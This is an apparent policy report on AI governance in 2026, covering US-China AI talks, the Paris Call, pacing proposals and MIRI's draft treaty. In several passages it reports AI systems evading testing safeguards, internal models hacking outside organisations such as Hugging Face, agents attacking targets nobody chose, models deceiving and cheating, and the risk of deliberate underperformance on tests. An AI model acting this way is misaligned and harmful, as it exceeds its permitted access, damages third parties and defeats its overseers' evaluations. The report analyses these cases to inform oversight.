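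Critics think WAICO is becoming a bloc. SESEC's article compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and treats it as part of a long effort to create an alternative to existing rules. Most members have limited technical capabilities, so they might adopt Chinese standards because Chinese suppliers and trainers bring them. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said WAICO was largely for show and lacked clear commitments. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open-source models than through diplomacy.

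Their complaint that few African countries were taking part looks wrong, since ten signed on the first day and three more joined later. They may have meant that few African leaders attended.

Kazakhstan is also hard to explain with the bloc theory. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare minerals, and three weeks later sent its deputy prime minister to sign up as a founding member of WAICO. Apparently a country can still take what it wants from both sides. Pax Silica also has some of the problems that critics find in WAICO. It has no public plan, and many of its 24 signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, because the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A country worried about losing that access has a good reason to sign up with China as well, whatever it thinks of Chinese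 leadership.

WAICO now looks more like a development agency with diplomatic benefits for China than a rival system of rules. That could change if members had to buy Chinese systems or vote with Beijing on standards in other organisations. In either role, it would do little to slow an AI race.

### New calls in late 2026

Smaller powers have grown impatient with the two leading powers. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They cited AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

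On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron persuaded companies as well as governments to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

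The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to build ways of shutting the models down, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages matters in a race because a company's most advanced system is often unreleased. All the signatories also promise to work on a common framework for evaluating models and to share warnings of serious incidents. The governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

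Other promises are weaker than they first appear. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they must meet only the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so companies in countries with lax standards need to do little. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA criticises the declaration for setting no shared limits on risk and no deadlines.

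The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that American companies can make international promises without their government, though two of their main competitors, Google and Meta, did not sign.

Two weeks later, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The Bridgetown Call to Action is itself mainly an appeal to governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. The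 Call is not binding and creates no organisation. Like the submissions to the Geneva Dialogue, it suggests that poorer countries will want a share of the technology in return for supporting safety rules.

Britain hopes to bring the major powers back together through the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the group. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

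The G20 is a better size than the UN for this purpose, and it includes the countries with the leading developers. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions, so either rival could weaken the Compact before signing it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Britain would have a stronger case for asking other countries to accept independent checks if it already required them at home.

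### American opposition to global control

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His reasons were mostly competitive. According to ABC News, he said America was leading China "by a lot", would keep its lead and would not stifle the industry's growth.

There is a reasonable argument for this position. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so it would give up more than any other country under a common limit, and most of the countries voting for the limit would give up nothing. It also has reason to doubt that a global body could detect Chinese cheating. But American law cannot restrain developers in China, so a US government that fears what they might build will need some kind of agreement with Beijing.

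The administration accepts some forms of cooperation. Besides signing the Delhi declaration, it persuaded 34 other countries in June to sign a joint statement on the opportunities of AI, and in September it proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. It seems to object mainly to bodies that could tell American companies what to do.

*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. This makes China sound more willing to accept limits than it has been, since it did not sign the Paris Call either.

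In July, the experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much that autumn unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model.

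## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

By December 2026 the United States and China had published matching statements on AI. Both governments said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials should hold a dialogue on AI, and that the two countries should set up an incident channel for telling each other about dangerous AI events. They had not agreed to limit or slow frontier AI. Other reported agreements, including one on military decisions, are known only from officials on one side.

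| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | Reported by one side only | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks took place | Each side's complaints about the other | No second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing important | Little cooperation until 2026 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No shared text on AI | China announced a dialogue in writing; American officials only spoke of one | A first session in September |
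| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | White House: both leaders will say "super intelligence" | A second session due in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No new commitment on AI | American side: humans in military decisions | No explanation of how it would work |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. The two sides issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts of the meeting, the United States complained of China's misuse of AI, and China complained of American restrictions.

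MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. By their account, the United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues instead that both sides relied on generalists and left out the institutions able to test frontier models. Chhabra worked at the National Security Council, which supports this explanation, although some of his delegation may have been specialists. The talks lapsed when the American administration changed in January 2025.

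The Lima statement has lasted longer. On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the sentence. Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of mid-2026.

The promise was also easy to make. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government's policy depended on the other's. Each already thought it unwise to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and they negotiated only when and where to announce the policy. The United States had adopted this policy in 2022. The statement provides no way to verify compliance, and it does not cover AI that warns or advises the person making the decision, who may have only minutes to question the AI. According to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, little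 further cooperation followed.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos did much to revive the talks. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and would not be released publicly. Anthropic let selected organisations, eventually about 150 in 15 countries, use the model to repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Both countries now had reason to worry, China because it could not examine the American model and the United States because it could not be sure who would build the next one.

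President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, announced an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. The Asia Society noted that China presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States had issued no statement about it.

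The two descriptions also differ in scope. Bessent's protocol concerned dangerous third parties, so the governments could agree on it without restraining themselves, while Guo's dialogue could cover almost anything. The Wire China cites American press reports that the summit itself was due to cover unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools. Neither government confirmed this. Mitchell reports in *Hegseth* that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, called talks about guardrails "productive" but added that it was "also our job to run the fastest".

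### The Washington summit, September 2026

Officials held the first session in New York shortly before Xi's state visit, during an eighth round of trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the countries' "first dialogue" on AI. The countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, but this was the first such dialogue under Trump and the first within the trade talks. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

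The presidents sounded far apart in public. On 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg reports that a few hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain "always under human control". In their private talks, Xi said the countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

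The two governments' written statements were more alike than their speeches. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical. Each establishes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither mentions pacing or limits.

The texts differ most in what they call the technology. The American text calls it "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI in general. The Chinese text calls it "AI", although the White House said the two leaders had agreed on "Super Intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If the countries ever negotiated a limit on "super intelligence", they would first have to settle whether the term covered every chatbot or only systems far more capable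 than people.

The administration also moved quickly to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### The Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi asks for better communication and coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It attributes the request to Xi alone and mentions neither an agreement on AI nor a November session of the dialogue. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*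 (2026).

The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails", but it did not list any. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

On television the next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

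The first version would be a large change, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows some weapons to select and attack targets without a person approving each one. The second version would probably change nothing, since neither country is known to let a machine start a major operation. China has not confirmed either version in writing, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Until one does, the understanding is better evidence of what the White House wanted to announce than of what the Chinese military will do.

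The disputes over chips continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

### How an incident channel would work

The September texts do not specify when a government would have to use the channel, what it would have to report, or who would answer. According to Stan, the White House did not define "incident".

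Bessent's proposal covers incidents that threaten national security. This leaves a lot to the judgement of the country where the accident happened. That country will be slow to admit that its own mistake threatens a rival. A list of events that must be reported would be harder to evade. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The criteria that Gomez and colleagues proposed, such as stolen model weights, could serve as a similar list for AI.

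The accidents of July 2026 suggest what a message should contain. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked other organisations' sites. If the models that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese state bank instead, the bank's engineers would have seen a skilled attack from American computers, and Beijing might well have blamed American intelligence.

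In its first message, Washington would have to tell China that nobody had ordered the attack, which systems the model had reached, which internet addresses it was using, and whether OpenAI had stopped it. China could then block the traffic instead of retaliating. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Washington could make its account more believable by sharing the model's activity logs, but these might reveal how the model got in, which would help Chinese hackers. Arms inspections involve the same trade-off between transparency and security.

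Someone with authority must also be on duty at all hours to read the message. They would need to reach the company, the cyber defence agencies and the armed forces within minutes, because an AI system can attack thousands of computers while officials work out whom to call.

### The record of earlier hotlines

The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and another between their defence ministries since 2008. In April 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, American officials could not reach senior Chinese leaders for many hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, once complained that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

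Other calls did get through. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack.

The closest precedent for the AI channel is a hotline on cybercrime, which Barack Obama and Xi agreed to in 2015. It was meant for cases where one country felt the other was not responding properly to its requests for help. The arrangement faded within a few years as relations worsened.

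These failures come from Chinese procedures and political choices rather than faulty equipment. Chinese officials often need permission from above before they can speak in a crisis, and Beijing has also refused contact to show displeasure. In August 2022 it suspended several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Some Chinese strategists also think hotlines encourage the United States to take risks near China's coast by making them seem safer.

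This last objection applies less to AI, because China would want to know quickly about a runaway American system. Even so, the channel would probably work better if duty officers exchanged routine messages every day, so that answering was a habit and not a political concession. American and Russian officials have used their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers this way since 1988. According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), the United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but China's one-page statement gave few details.

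### Unofficial dialogues

Experts from the two countries kept talking when their governments did not, through unofficial dialogues often called Track 2. These let participants try out ideas without committing their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University, for example, began one on AI and national security in 2019.

The best-known forum on frontier AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its Western participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. Its Chinese participants have included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, has also signed some of its statements.

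| Meeting | Main requests | Nearest official or company measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models; a third of AI research budgets for safety | The EU requires notification of the largest models; nobody adopted the spending target |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers | At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to set their own limits |
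| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between governments; proof of safety from developers; research on verification | The incident channel of September 2026 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of human control before deployment; red lines that others can verify | None between the United States and China |

Of the official agreements, the incident channel most closely matches a request, but the scientists in Venice wanted something much broader. They imagined national authorities that would coordinate with one another and eventually an international body that could set model registration standards and warning thresholds.

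It is hard to tell how much influence the scientists had. A nuclear-style hotline is an obvious idea, and Bessent could have got it from many places. The Chinese government was already using the phrase "human control" in October 2023, the month of the first meeting. The dialogues probably mattered more by giving scientists in both countries a common list of dangers. Several Chinese participants are prominent enough for officials to listen to them. But most participants already worried about losing control of AI, so their agreement is a poor guide to what generals or company executives would accept.

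### Talks on pacing or a technical exchange

Before the September session, American experts disagreed about what the official dialogue should try to do. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted the United States to ask China directly whether it would consider pacing. Its report proposed five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing
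- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control of AI

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from China. In a post that many observers took as Beijing's terms for the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked the United States to distinguish such threats from "merely technological competition" and asked for proof that any rules would bind American companies. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has mostly met the second condition, because it has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone. This assessment is generous, because the framework behind the restrictions is secret and officially voluntary, and China could hardly check whether the United States applies it equally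 strictly to everyone.

MacCarthy and Schonander want a much smaller dialogue. Technical experts would meet regularly to explain how they test for and reduce a short list of dangers, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions. The agenda would exclude export controls, China's open-source policy and access to American models, and the talks would not aim even for shared norms. The two sides might discuss limits on AI later, once they trust each other more.

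Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, is somewhere between them. He would keep the talks narrow while tightening chip controls, but he also wants agreements that place some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. China might well refuse to sign while the United States was tightening the controls.

Much of the disagreement is about how much time there is. MacCarthy and Schonander's method, modeled on the Lima statement, builds trust slowly and suits problems that each country would want to solve even if the other did nothing. But pacing puts a country that does it alone at a disadvantage, so parallel, unconditional steps are unlikely to produce it. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was describing what a state does in a trust game when it expects its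 rival to race, and only a conditional promise can change that expectation.

A technical exchange could still make such a promise easier, because comparing test results is a good way to narrow disagreement about the danger. The Center for American Progress suggested starting with something similar, an American briefing on the Hugging Face attack. Its proposal therefore includes most of what MacCarthy and Schonander want. Its question about pacing adds a risk, because China might suspect a trick to hold it back, but the risk seems worth taking because China could decline.

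September's results were closer to the smaller plan. The countries agreed on the red phone and a further meeting, but not on a definition of a threat, a working group on pacing or public safety research. The presidents also did not issue the joint statement on loss of control.

### Who speaks for each government

Neither country has given one institution clear authority over frontier AI. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because the officials who understand the models cannot make decisions about them, and the decision-makers do not know how to test them.

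In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing frontier models but cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office both want a larger role. The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have secretly tested Anthropic's models since 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

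An executive order of June 2026 began to connect these agencies. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, to run classified tests of the models' cyber abilities. The scheme is voluntary and does not cover most other dangers, such as loss of control.

Similarly, Asia Society finds no Chinese body with a clear mandate to judge how dangerous a frontier model is. China's internet regulator, industry ministry, science ministry, security services and military all have some responsibility for AI, and the country has a network of technical institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. So even if both presidents wanted an agreement on dangerous capabilities, it is not obvious who would decide whether a particular model has those capabilities.

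For now, trade negotiators are in charge of the AI dialogue. Bessent has Trump's confidence, which the officials in Geneva could not have offered, but the Treasury has few staff who know about AI. The arrangement also ties AI safety to tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt the dialogue, and either government could demand a trade concession for continuing it. Whether the tariff truce lasts may depend on the next meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

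## What agreements to slow AI development have been proposed?

Proposals range from voluntary safety audits, which six American companies accepted in September 2026, to a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence for decades. By December 2026, no proposal that would slow frontier AI was in force. The longer the delay a proposal aims for, the more it depends on China, because Chinese developers are only months behind.

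| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would join | When it would start | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing, but it adds audits | Six American companies | On signing | Perhaps when a law replaces it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet | The US government and other countries | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Speed of progress, especially by AI that improves itself | Companies, then democracies, then rivals such as China | Outside evaluators at once, the rest by agreement | No date; progress waits for safety work |
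| Call for a prohibition, October 2025 | All development of superintelligence | Not specified | At once | After scientific consensus and public support |
| Plan A | All advances during a pause | Governments | Agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 | Restart in 2040 |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs, some research, unmonitored chips | The United States and China, then nearly every state | When both governments are willing | When superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps after decades |

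### The White House accord

President Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its title uses the administration's term for AI in general. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that they agreed to set up:

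- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking other systems and to meet regularly to agree on standards. They did not promise to slow down, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

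The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump is also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

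The board committees may be the most useful part. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who heard from safety staff might have acted on such warnings. But the timetable is odd, because the companies must hire their outside auditors by 31 December, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

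### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading American AI companies and several smaller ones published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 after a week. Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

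The signatories were mainly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes their claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

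The signatories did not ask any company to slow down or say what level of danger should trigger a slowdown or who should declare one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of them want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them, but don't want a pause.

The request was modest, which probably explains why so many people from rival companies signed it. Some supporters have interpreted it more broadly. The American congressman Josh Gottheimer called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" when he endorsed the statement (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The tools would take years to build, so it makes sense to start before anyone agrees on when to use them.

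The signatories also had a commercial reason to turn to Washington. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Government rules could hold them all to the same limit at once.

OpenAI's policy shows why a company's private promise to stop is a poor substitute for an agreement. The company has pledged to pause development if a model reaches its "critical" level of risk, until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the July break-in may have met that threshold. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, but it has not confirmed whether the model reached the critical level.

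### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed slowing down immediately, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the July attack had shown that a large group of AI agents could pursue a goal fanatically and attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

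The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would work in the company's offices with badges and laptops, check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

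In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need their governments' help, partly because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption to work on safety. That is true of its own precautions, but a joint limit might still require one.

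The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's options for it, from least to most ambitious. The first are a ban on a few dangerous uses and then common tests, both of which he later proposed to the Security Council. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argues that going somewhat more slowly would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

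A speed limit on AI development, however, has no obvious unit, unlike a cap on missiles. Governments could measure progress by test scores, computing power or the share of research that AI does by itself. But developers could deliberately score low on tests, and better methods can produce more capable models from the same computing power. Any of these measures would also need regular revision as the technology changed.

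An open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked developers in March 2023 to wait at least six months before training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks this made little sense then, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so developers could use the extra time to learn from them. He believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

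In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that American law should include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic had earlier sounded more open to a pause. According to a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, one of the company's reports advocated a way for leading laboratories to slow or pause the training of frontier models together, under strict conditions.

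In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of these measures but finds the strategy behind them inadequate. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic succeeds commercially with responsible practices and competitors copy those practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, so its competitors copy that too. Amodei partly concedes this, accepting that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

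### A prohibition and a timetable

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed it. More than 100,000 others have since added their names.

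The two conditions for lifting the ban are the most precise part of the statement, but both leave room for dispute. A few determined dissenters could deny that a consensus existed, and the public might approve in one country but not in another. The statement also gives no way to recognise superintelligence before someone has built it. Any treaty would need to set a limit well short of that point, and inspectors would need to be able to tell when developers had reached it.

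Plan A instead sets dates for an agreement (2029), a pause (2035) and a restart (2040). It comes from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The six years between the agreement and the pause would allow much more preparation than an emergency halt. A known restart date might also make the pause easier for governments and investors to accept. But safety research may not be finished by 2040, so governments would still need a way to decide then whether restarting was safe. If Amodei is right about the next six to twelve months, an agreement in 2029 would also come too late for the first serious danger.

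### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later.

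The treaty limits the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times their proposed upper limit. They set the limit cautiously low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. People could still use existing models.

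The proposal would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. At half their full speed, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. The chip rule would therefore make a secret violation of the upper limit very slow, but it would do less to slow a violation of the lower one.

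Limits on computing power are not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. If the amount needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years a training run at the limit could produce a model as capable as one that takes eight times as much computing power today. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. This ban may be the hardest part to enforce, because researchers can develop ideas without using a data centre.

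All countries would eventually have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under their proposal, states that joined would receive security guarantees and access to computing power for permitted uses, while those that refused would face economic sanctions.

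They are unusually frank about the treaty's drawbacks. The world would go without some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The treaty could also create opportunities for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with current methods could well cause human extinction, and because the halt might have to last for decades.

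In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their plan was technically sufficient but warned that progress in AI could weaken it, and AI has advanced a great deal since. They also acknowledged that the political will did not exist. Their staged version, which builds up to the full treaty, seems more realistic because governments could begin by locating and tracking chips without first agreeing that superintelligence threatens extinction.

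### Threats in place of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed restraint through deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that fear of this response would deter the attempt. A rival could begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

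Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects has the advantage of requiring neither a signed agreement nor trust. But deterrence works only if each side knows what the other will not tolerate. Nuclear deterrence relies on an unmistakable event, a missile launch, whereas a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one. A government might miss the real threat or attack a harmless project, and the victim might retaliate. Threats also do little to prevent accidents, because a state that was not seeking dominance could lose control of its AI without first provoking sabotage.

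Deterrence and treaties could work together. A government that expected sabotage would have more reason to accept inspections to prove its projects were harmless. But the two sides would need to agree on a limit so that inspectors knew what to look for.

### Objections to slowing down

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting Anthropic, the company winning the race, set its pace. A slowdown that preserved the existing order would suit Anthropic very well. It had overtaken OpenAI, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion.

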